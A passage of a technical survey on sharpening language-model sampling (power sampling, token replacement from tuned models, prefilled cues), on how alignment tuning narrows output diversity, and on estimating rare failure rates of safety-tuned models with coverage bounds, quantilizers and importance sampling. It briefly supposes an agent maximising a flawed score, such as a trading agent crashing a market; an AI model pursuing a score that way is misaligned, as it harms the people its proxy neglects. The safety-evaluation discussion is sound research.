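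Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but contrary to a common assumption, it differs from raising the probability of whole texts to a power. A temperature of 1/α raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at each step without regard to what follows. Suppose the correct text has a unique first token with probability 0.01, and all the wrong texts share another. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the correct first token about once in 96 million draws. Karan and Du explain that the whole-text power favours tokens that lead to a few likely endings, whereas a low temperature also favours tokens whose probability comes from many unlikely endings.

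### Approximating the target

Nobody can compute Z_α(x) for a real model, because the sum has too many terms. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that needs only the relative probability of two texts. It works as follows:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the response so far and regenerate everything after it.
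3. Replace the old version with the new one with probability min(1, [π₀(new)^α × q(old|new)] / [π₀(old)^α × q(new|old)]), where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat the second and third steps ten times, then add the next block.

If the proposals came from the base model at temperature 1, the ratio in the third step would simplify to (π₀(new)/π₀(old))^(α−1). At α = 4, the algorithm would always accept a more likely ending and would accept one that is half as likely with probability 1/8.

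With enough steps the output follows π_α, but the number required can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In the example with one correct text, π_α gives that text a probability of 91%, but the low-temperature proposals would practically never include its first token, so ten steps per block would almost certainly miss it.

Karan and Du estimate that generating T tokens this way takes about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, or 8.84 times as many for their average maths response of 679 tokens. They compared the results with GRPO training on the MATH dataset. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on competition maths (MATH500) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

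| Starting model | Benchmark | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

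Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on maths for both Qwen models and beat it on programming, which the training had not covered. But lowering the temperature alone produced much of the improvement over ordinary sampling, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with the Phi model is weak evidence for power sampling, because GRPO had barely improved that model at maths and had made it worse at programming.

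With several attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling did better than both the base model and GRPO, and its pass@k curve met the base model's at the largest k. Power sampling therefore found correct answers in fewer attempts, but the curves don't show that it solved any problems the base model couldn't.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

Later work made the method faster. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use short trial continuations to estimate which next tokens lead to likely endings. Their method takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding and is up to ten times as fast as MCMC. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, grow many partial responses in parallel, weight each one, and periodically replace low-weight ones with copies of the others. They report accuracy comparable to MCMC at 7 to 40 times the speed.

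Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these samplers gets close to π_α with a realistic amount of computation. As α rose, the MCMC sampler behaved much like a simple hill climber, accepting almost only likelier versions and then no longer moving. In a Power-SMC run with 64 partial responses, the weights were so uneven after 64 tokens that only about eight responses effectively counted. By the end, all the responses descended from six distinct beginnings. The likelihood of Power-SMC's outputs also hardly changed between α = 1.5 and α = 4, although the target changes a great deal.

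If the samplers mainly pick likely texts, a simpler selection rule should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most likely. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.0% accuracy on MATH500, against 70.6% with Power-SMC and 63.1% with low temperature alone. This method and Power-SMC scored the same on the instruction-tuned version of the model and were one point apart on Phi-3.5-mini. Best-of-16, scored by average log-probability per token, achieved about half of the gain over low temperature on Qwen2.5-7B. They also report that best-of-16 beat Power-SMC with all three models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but the margins were all below one percentage point on about 200 questions, too small to mean much.

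To test whether the power target is worth reaching, they trained a model towards it. The optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). With a reward of r = β(α − 1) × log π₀, this becomes π₀ × π₀^(α−1) = π₀^α, which is the power target. The reward depends only on the base model's probabilities, so the training needs no reference answers.

The trained model gave the best results of any method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. On Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC at maths (43.6% against 46.6%). When training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the responses became too short to be useful.

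The target itself causes the collapse. Suppose a base model stops at once with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes long responses, none with a probability above 10⁻²³. At α = 4, stopping at once has a weight of 0.001⁴, or 10⁻¹². All the long responses together have a weight of at most 10⁻⁶⁹, because each one's weight is its probability times a factor of at most (10⁻²³)³. Practically every sample from the target would therefore stop at once. The power does make a rare output common here, but that output is empty. The approximate samplers avoided this in the experiments because they stayed far from their target.

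A mild power may be more useful than a high one for finding rare successes. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training towards α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k above the untuned model's, while higher powers lowered it. Talwar and colleagues conclude that mild sharpening brings out reasoning that the model seldom samples. This result comes from one model and one benchmark, and the training for each power continued from the previous one.

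### Sharpening and majority votes

The power α applies to each text's probability separately, so it can make a wrong answer with one likely wording more probable than a correct answer with many. Suppose three correct texts have probability 0.2 each and one wrong text has 0.3. At α = 4, the correct answer's share drops from 60% to 37%, while the wrong answer's rises from 30% to 62%.

This matters for majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several responses and returns the most common answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight ordinary responses to each problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each response by π₀³, the correction needed for α = 4. Weighting lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on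 a set of olympiad-style maths problems.

In the case examined in detail, the average share of weight on correct responses rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072 because the leading wrong answers gained even more. The effect of the same exponent also varies widely between problems, depending on how far apart the responses' log-probabilities are. If the most likely response leads the next by 2 nats, it gets about 400 times as much weight, and the "vote" amounts to choosing that response.

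The experiment therefore tests this kind of choice among eight samples more than true sampling from π_α. For Nemotron, choosing this way did worse than taking a single random response, which scored 21.5% on the same problems. Yang and colleagues replace the raw probabilities with each response's rank within its group and cap the extra weight. This removed the large losses. Their version beat the equal vote in five of the nine cases and never fell more than about one point behind it.

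### A harder test

Power sampling's early successes were mostly on problems the base model already solves fairly often. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests it on harder ones, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The researchers then changed how the base model generates responses and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

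Power sampling, using the MCMC sampler with α = 4 and eight independent runs per problem, improved pass@1 on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models. This gain is much smaller than in the original study, at least partly because the ordinary samples here already used a temperature of 0.6. Power sampling solved slightly fewer problems in total than ordinary sampling. With Qwen3-4B, eight runs solved 400 of the 500 problems, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling, and only two of the 400 were problems that ordinary sampling had missed.

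On AIME it brought no consistent gain. The table shows pass@1 in percent, where "greedy" means always taking the likeliest next token.

| Base model | Year | Greedy | Ordinary | Power | RL-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| | 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

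Power sampling made the outputs worse in other ways. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Models tend to give high probability to text that is already repeating itself, so a sampler that favours likely text can easily keep repeating it.

A possible objection to the negative result is that the sampler resampled at the wrong positions. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the power target differs from the base model mainly at a small number of uncertain positions, and that resampling anywhere else wastes computation. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, also change where the sampler cuts a response. The AIME study ran a similar test, resampling only where a classifier predicted a large difference between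 the base and tuned models. Pass@1 was 9.84%, no better than ordinary sampling. The negative result still applies only to one setting of α, one number of steps and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

### Borrowing a few tokens from the tuned model

The same study then tested a procedure called RL-replace, which compares the two models' most likely next tokens at every step, given the text so far. If the tokens differ, it uses the tuned model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. This resembles the cross-sampling in *Sparse but Critical*, but it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

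The tuned model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose to 18.44%. This increase was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. The AIME results (in percent) for Qwen3-4B with different kinds of help were as follows:

| Procedure | pass@1 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
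| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, taking the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| RL-replace | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Tuned model | 19.32 | 40.00 |

Every RL-replace response on AIME began with "Alright", the tuned model's usual opening. Forcing only this word recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, which was most of the improvement. Using the base model's most likely token at the positions where the two models differed gave less than a third of this further gain, so the benefit comes mainly from the tuned model's choices and only partly from avoiding random ones.

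Replacing a single token can lead the base model to correct a wrong answer, as one of the 2025 problems shows. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families with 51 and 67 members, which share the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 times. In one RL-replace response, the text had just reached the sum of 118, and the base model's most likely next token would have started a new section. That token was replaced with the tuned model's choice, "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check for overlap by itself and corrected the answer.

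Words such as "Wait" can't simply be added by rule. When the researchers made the base model write it at fixed kinds of position, pass@1 fell to 4.5%, even though the tuned model uses it about six times per response. About three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording. The base model's uncertainty predicted very well where the two models would differ most, but none of the rules tested could supply the right token there.

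As with the inserted tokens in *Sparse but Critical*, the base model would almost never sample all of the tuned model's replacement tokens on its own. Each replacement differs from the base model's most likely token, so its base probability is at most one half. A response contains around 250 replacements, so their combined probability is below about 2⁻²⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁷⁵.

With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the tuned model 61.4%, and the RL-replace hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the tuned model is 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is 5.9 points, but the interval, from −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, in proportions that matched the hybrid's pass@1, solved only 61.5%. Combining the models within a response therefore did better than mixing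 their finished responses. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with the base model at 68.3%, the tuned model at 66.8% and the hybrid at 72.5%.

The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, not the same amount of computation. RL-replace runs both models at every token, and its responses are nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model could therefore make several times as many attempts with the same computation, and its score was still rising at 256 attempts. Lucky guesses may also explain part of RL-replace's lead over the tuned model, because the study grades only the final answer and RL-replace's answers are more varied.

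### What a fixed opening does to a response's probability

Let c be an opening and y the rest of the response. The base model's probability for the two together is

π₀(c, y|x) = π₀(c|x) × π₀(y|x, c).

Prefilling supplies the opening c of the response, which sets the first factor, π₀(c|x), to 1. Every response that begins with c becomes 1/π₀(c|x) times as likely, and every other response becomes impossible. Prefilling can therefore raise a response from the bottom of the ranking, which raising the base model's probabilities to a power cannot do. Suppose response C always begins with words that have probability 0.0002, and half of all sampled continuations of those words lead to C. Prefilling those words raises the probability of C from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, which is higher than its probability under the tuned policy.

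The base models were already fairly likely to produce the effective openings that Wang and colleagues found. Fixing the opening makes responses that begin with it only about 7 times as likely for Olmo-3-7B (a paragraph break, then "Okay") and about 25 times as likely for Qwen3-14B ("Alright,"). The Qwen opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87%, a smaller gain than Olmo's.

The effect of a cue depends on the model, the task and where the cue is inserted. The Olmo cue improved all five benchmarks in the study, by factors of 1.4 to 1.9. The Qwen cue improved four maths benchmarks but left programming unchanged, and the researchers found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. In Olmo, inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave an accuracy of around 70%, but inserting it in later paragraphs gave 23% to 30%, lower than with no cue.

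Wang and colleagues trace the effect to training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with "Okay". When they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the training, a paragraph break followed by "Chicken" became a reasoning cue. With this cue, the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model given the same cue but trained on the unedited data.

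The old cue also still worked after the edit, which is the clearest example of a capability that sampling would miss by one route. The probability of "Okay" after the paragraph break had fallen from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million, so an ordinary sampler would need around two million draws from that point to see the word once. Yet when the researchers supplied it, the model scored 38.3%, slightly higher than with the new cue.

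### When a cue counts as blind sampling

Supplying a prefix does part of the search in advance. If the base model produces that opening with probability p, supplying it saves about 1/p draws. Taking the opening from a tuned model's outputs, as with "Alright" in the AIME experiments, uses the tuned model for that part of the search, even if the base model writes everything that follows. Choosing a cue because "Okay" opens most of the reasoning examples in the training data also uses information that the base model's samples alone would not have revealed.

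The cues that Wang and colleagues selected for their main experiments meet a stricter standard, because the selection used no correct answers and no outputs from a tuned model. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens with the highest average likelihood across 30 maths problems. After each opening, they sampled 16 responses per problem from the base model, or 9,600 in total, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. For Olmo, the chosen cue scored 77.3% in a wider test of 500 openings, within about one point of the best.

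Such a search relies on agreement between answers, which is a sensible guide for maths but doesn't help with open-ended writing or with a failure nobody has yet thought to look for. The search also tries only likely openings. "Okay" without the paragraph break worked almost as well for Olmo when supplied, but it ranked 542nd among possible first tokens, far below the cut-off. For Qwen3-4B, the base model in the AIME experiments, the search chose "To determine" with one of its two prompts instead of the tuned model's "Alright".

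Trying more openings would eventually find the unlikely ones. At most 1/p openings of a given length can have a probability of p or more, so trying them in order of likelihood finds an opening of probability p within 1/p candidates. Ordinary sampling takes about 1/p draws on average to produce the same opening, so in the worst case the search needs about as many attempts for a single prompt. Searching saves computation when the result is reused, because an opening that works on 30 problems may work on thousands of others without a new search.

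## What alignment tuning does to rare outputs

Most of the comparisons so far used problems with checkable answers. Developers also tune models to follow instructions and to write what people prefer, and researchers usually call the results aligned models. A request for a story or advice has many acceptable responses, so this tuning can make good outputs rare as well as bad ones. We therefore also need to ask whether the tuned policy can still reach the base model's outputs.

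### Coverage in both directions

The coverage profile used so far, Cov_N(π‖π₀), is the share of the tuned policy's responses that tuning has made at least N times more likely. Swapping the models gives Cov_N(π₀‖π), the share of the base model's responses that tuning has made at least N times less likely.

Suppose a base model answers a request for a joke with one of ten jokes, each with probability 0.1. After tuning, one joke has probability 0.9991 and each of the others 0.0001. No joke has become more than ten times as likely, so Cov_N(π‖π₀) is zero for N of 10 or more. But the other nine jokes, which made up 90% of the base model's output, are now 1,000 times less likely, so Cov_1000(π₀‖π) is 0.9. The base model needs ten draws on average to produce the joke the tuned policy tells most often, while the tuned policy needs 10,000 on average to produce any given one of the others.

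The running example with responses A, B and C shows the opposite pattern. Tuning made C 2,000 times as likely, so Cov_1000(π‖π₀) is 0.2, but it did not cut any response's probability by half or more, so Cov_2(π₀‖π) is zero.

Anyone with both models can estimate Cov_N(π₀‖π) by drawing responses from the base model and scoring them under both. The diversity studies below instead measure how varied each model's outputs are, which is only a rough substitute. For example, a policy that outputs one joke 99% of the time and otherwise samples from the base model has very little variety, but no response is more than 100 times less likely than it is under the base model. A few hundred draws from the policy can therefore still produce anything the base model often produces.

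### Agreement on single tokens

An influential early study suggested that tuning changes little. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 instructions, always taking its most likely next token. They checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

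The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or parts of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". They were most common near the start of a response. Words that carried factual content were usually the base model's first choice too. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mainly teaches style and that knowledge comes from pretraining.

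As with RLVR, agreement on most tokens doesn't make whole responses likely. At these rates, the base model's probability of producing a typical 500-token response from the chat model would be below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The study also followed only the chat model's most likely response to each instruction, so it gives no information about the chat model's rare outputs.

Later work partly confirms the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) stored the changes it classes as superficial in a small add-on. Attaching this add-on to a model that had lost its safety tuning restored 88% of the effects of alignment, with no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) agrees that much of the difference is in a small set of stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

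### Prompting a base model to imitate a tuned one

If tuning mostly teaches style, a few examples in the prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which gives the base model general instructions and three example answers. In their evaluation, base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL still fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a standard test of chat assistants, especially with stronger base models. Adding more high-quality examples narrowed the gap.

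A base model can earn the same quality score with quite different responses, so these results don't show whether it covers the tuned policy's outputs. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the responses themselves, measuring similarity as the number of word stems two responses share divided by the number of different stems across both. With their most informative prompt, the best of five responses from the Llama 2 base model had an average similarity to the chat model's response of 0.33 on one set of open-ended questions and 0.31 on another. Two responses from the chat model averaged 0.34 and 0.36 on the same sets.

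The base model had a lot of help from its prompt, which contained the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer it was supposed to imitate. The comparison also favours the base model because it sets the best of five base responses against an average pair of chat responses. The experiment shows that a base model can turn a summary into a response much like the tuned one, but not how many draws it would need to arrive at that content from the question alone.

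### How much variety tuning removes

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures variety with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among. It is exp(H/L), where H is the entropy of the model's whole responses and L is their length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among three tokens would have a branching factor of 3.

Across 50 samples per prompt from Llama models, tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. On a story-writing task with another set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO then lowered it to 2.17.

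Over 100 tokens, reducing the effective number of choices per token from 4.05 to 2.17 cuts the effective number of texts from about 10⁶¹ to 10³⁴. That still leaves a vast number of texts, though many of them may tell much the same story. Yang and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, so their results describe the range of ordinary outputs and leave out the far tail.

The loss is easier to see in random choices, where the right distribution is known. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 base models and four tuned versions of each for a random whole number from 0 to 10, collecting 1,500 answers from each model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, but the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own tuned versions gave it most of the time.

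When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned ones most often repeated none, which happens in only about one in 650 truly random sequences. The base models most often had three repeats, as random sequences do. In a hiding game against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities, the 70B base model won 51 percentage points more rounds than it lost. The tuned versions ranged from 6 points ahead to 38 behind. Perfectly random hiding would have finished 71 points ahead.

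A model that strongly prefers one answer can still produce the others if it is sampled enough times. If a model answered 7 with probability 0.9 and each of ten other numbers with probability 0.01, each of those ten would be about nine times rarer than under a uniform choice, but 300 draws would include any given one 95% of the time.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output diversity through each stage of tuning for Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives changes as percentage points of the base model's diversity.

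| Tuned version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, when it learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models. Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model but used more varied sources, and it recovered some of that variety before DPO reduced it again. The tuned models often used a wider range of words even as their responses became more similar in meaning. On creative writing, Think's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, a loss that counting different wordings would have missed.

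### Why tuning favours common outputs

The training objective is part of the explanation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if one response has the highest reward, maximising reward alone puts all the probability on it. The usual KL penalty prevents this collapse but does little to protect responses the policy has already made rare.

In the joke example, the KL divergence KL(π‖π₀), which RLHF penalises, is 2.29 nats. Removing the other nine jokes completely would raise it only to 2.30, because it is an average over the tuned policy's responses, which hardly ever include those jokes. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), would rise from about 6 nats to infinity. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) suggests the direction of the penalty as a plausible cause of lost diversity. Researchers call KL(π‖π₀) "mode-seeking" because it lets a policy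 settle on a few likely responses, or modes.

Penalised reinforcement learning amounts to minimising the KL divergence of the policy from the theoretical optimum, averaged over the policy's own responses. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that averaging over the optimum's responses instead would encourage the policy to cover them all, but would require sampling from the optimum, which it describes as intractable.

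A stronger penalty should help, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a KL penalty does preserve diversity when the base model is reasonably capable, though it lowers training accuracy somewhat. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that raising the penalty too far would keep the policy too close to a model that suits people's preferences less well. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity even without a penalty, but this may be mainly because training changed them little. Their accuracy on school maths problems was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model.

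Think's large loss during supervised fine-tuning is likely due to the narrow range of the training examples. The objective can't explain the loss, because fine-tuning heavily penalises a model that gives any training example a tiny probability.

Human raters may add another bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text, so that the reward for a response is its true quality plus α × log π₀(y|x). Substituting this into the KL-penalised optimum gives

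π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good responses, the tuned policy follows the power distribution from the previous section, so the rarest responses lose the largest share of their probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical response more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. But typical text may also be clearer, which is a real advantage. The estimates also use log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. At β = 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula gives a γ of 6.7, but if the bias applies to the average per token, γ is only about 1.06 for a 100-token response. The data are therefore better evidence that a bias exists than of how large it is.

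West and Potts found a similar preference in a small poetry contest with 720 comparisons of poems on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Readers' overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

Changing only how responses open can also make many of them rare at once. Suppose tuning raises the probability of starting with "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.99, but keeps the relative probabilities of the other openings and the probabilities of what follows each opening the same. The total probability of the other openings falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so every response that starts with one of them becomes 90 times less likely.

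Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a word whenever the Llama-3-70B base model was unsure of its next token. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell. The base model therefore already had narrow continuations, and a few words from a tuned model were enough to bring them out. Openings aren't the only cause of similar answers, though. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without their usual reasoning, the answers stayed just as similar on almost every task.

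### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that changes the prompt instead of the model. The prompt might ask for five jokes, each with its probability, and can specify that every probability should be below 0.10. A tuned model is most likely to answer "tell me a joke" with one typical joke, but to answer this prompt with a varied list.

In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more, and the researchers report no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of diversity, but they tested removing the reasoning, not asking for several answers. The variety of a policy's outputs can differ greatly from prompt to prompt.

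It is much less clear whether the method recovers the base distribution. The best evidence comes from asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus, while ordinary prompting kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. But this is a list of 50 well-known names, and a name's frequency in a corpus isn't the probability that a base model would answer the prompt with it. For stories or jokes, a diversity score could return to the base model's level even if the base model rarely writes any of the recovered responses.

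Asking the model to state probabilities may not be essential either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers at once. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simpler request covered 92.8% of the possibilities, against 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The benefit may therefore come mostly from requesting many answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. This is an efficient way to find alternatives that a user can ask for, but a list written to be varied doesn't show how often the model would produce each item on its own.

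### Wanted and unwanted narrowing

Alignment tuning is meant to make some outputs rare. Suppose a base model gives harmful replies to 20% of a set of requests, and the tuned policy to 0.001%. The earlier inequality also holds with the models swapped, π₀(S) ≤ M × π(S) + Cov_M(π₀‖π), so Cov_1000(π₀‖π) must be at least 0.19. Successful safety tuning therefore guarantees that the tuned policy covers the base model poorly, and a large value alone is no cause for concern. To find unwanted narrowing, we could calculate the profile using only the base responses that a checker or a person accepts.

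Karouzos and colleagues drew a similar distinction for diversity of meaning by measuring it again among correct responses only. On tasks with strict formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it came from good answers becoming more alike. The share was 57% to 64% for maths, and 38% and under 10% for two sets of programming problems. Much of the variety lost in programming had therefore consisted of different mistakes, although the tuned models' correct solutions were still more alike in program structure.

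Lake and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about open-ended questions. When a base response contained information missing from the chat model's response, that information was usually unhelpful. The chat model also combined points that the base model spread over several responses. On controversial questions, its answers averaged 412 words, compared with the base model's 37, and were much more likely to present both sides. Even when tuning loses no useful information, the exact text of a combined answer can be extremely unlikely under the base model, and the exact text of a short one-sided answer can become extremely unlikely after tuning.

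This reassuring result comes from 7-billion-parameter models and two sets of questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the Olmo 3 study, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity of meaning on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. The vector measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Settling this would require sampling the base model's views on each question and checking how often the tuned model still expresses them.

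## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Safety tuning can leave a failure so rare that ordinary tests miss it. Sampling the base model can help bound how often the tuned policy fails this way. If a million base-model responses contain no such failure, the base model's failure rate, π₀(S), is below about 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The earlier inequality, π(S) ≤ M × π₀(S) + Cov_M, then limits the tuned policy's failure rate, π(S). If M is 1,000 and Cov_M is 0.01, that limit is about 0.003 + 0.01, or 1.3%.

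More than three quarters of that limit comes from the 1% of tuned output with ratios of 1,000 or more, about which the base sample gives no information. Ten million clean base draws would lower the limit only to 1.03%, and no number of draws would bring it below 1%.

A smaller Cov_M would help, but proving that it is small takes as many tuned responses as looking for the failure directly. Showing that Cov_M is below one in a million takes about three million tuned responses, as calculated earlier. If none of those responses is a failure, they already show that the tuned policy's failure rate is below one in a million, so the base sample was unnecessary. The problem is worse for long responses. The agent trajectories described earlier had log ratios of hundreds of nats, so Cov_1000 may be close to 1, which would make the limit useless.

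### Policies that cap the ratio

The inequality is much more useful when a policy's construction rules out large ratios, because nobody then has to measure Cov_M. Best-of-n caps the ratio at n, and Jessica Taylor's quantilizers cap it by design. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, explains the motive for quantilizers. An agent that maximises a score may find solutions nobody wanted if the score leaves out something people care about. For example, a trading agent might make money even if doing so crashes the market.

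A quantilizer ranks the base model's responses by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base model's probability. In the running example, if the score ranks C above B and B above A, B and C together make up the top 10%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns B 99.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time, so each is ten times as likely as under the base model.

A quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as its base model does, so it fails at most 1/q times as often, even if the score happens to reward the failure. With q = 0.01, a million base draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the quantilizer's failure rate.

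The same cap limits what the policy can achieve. On the programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues, the base model succeeded less than once in 4,300 attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01, which can raise that rate at most 100-fold, could therefore solve at most about 2.3% of them, whereas reinforcement learning reached nearly 100%. The cap must also apply to whole responses or trajectories, because an agent that chooses each of ten actions with a separate 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base model.

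### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Most tuned policies have no such cap, so developers have to estimate their failure rates from samples. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, an estimate with a standard error of 3% takes about 100 million ordinary draws. Importance sampling, described earlier with the base model supplying the draws, can take far fewer if they come from a proposal, a model ρ that fails more often than the tuned policy:

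π(S) = the average of 1[y ∈ S] × π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) over responses y drawn from ρ,

where 1[y ∈ S] is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a failing text has probability 10⁻⁶ under the tuned policy and 10⁻² under the proposal, each appearance counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure.

The ideal proposal is the tuned policy restricted to its failures. Every weight would then equal π(S), so a single draw would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing π(S), so practical methods look for a proposal close to the ideal one.

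Suppose a tuned policy fails in two ways, with probabilities of 4 and 6 in a million. The table compares two proposal distributions, assuming that both keep the policy's relative probabilities for texts within each kind of failure.

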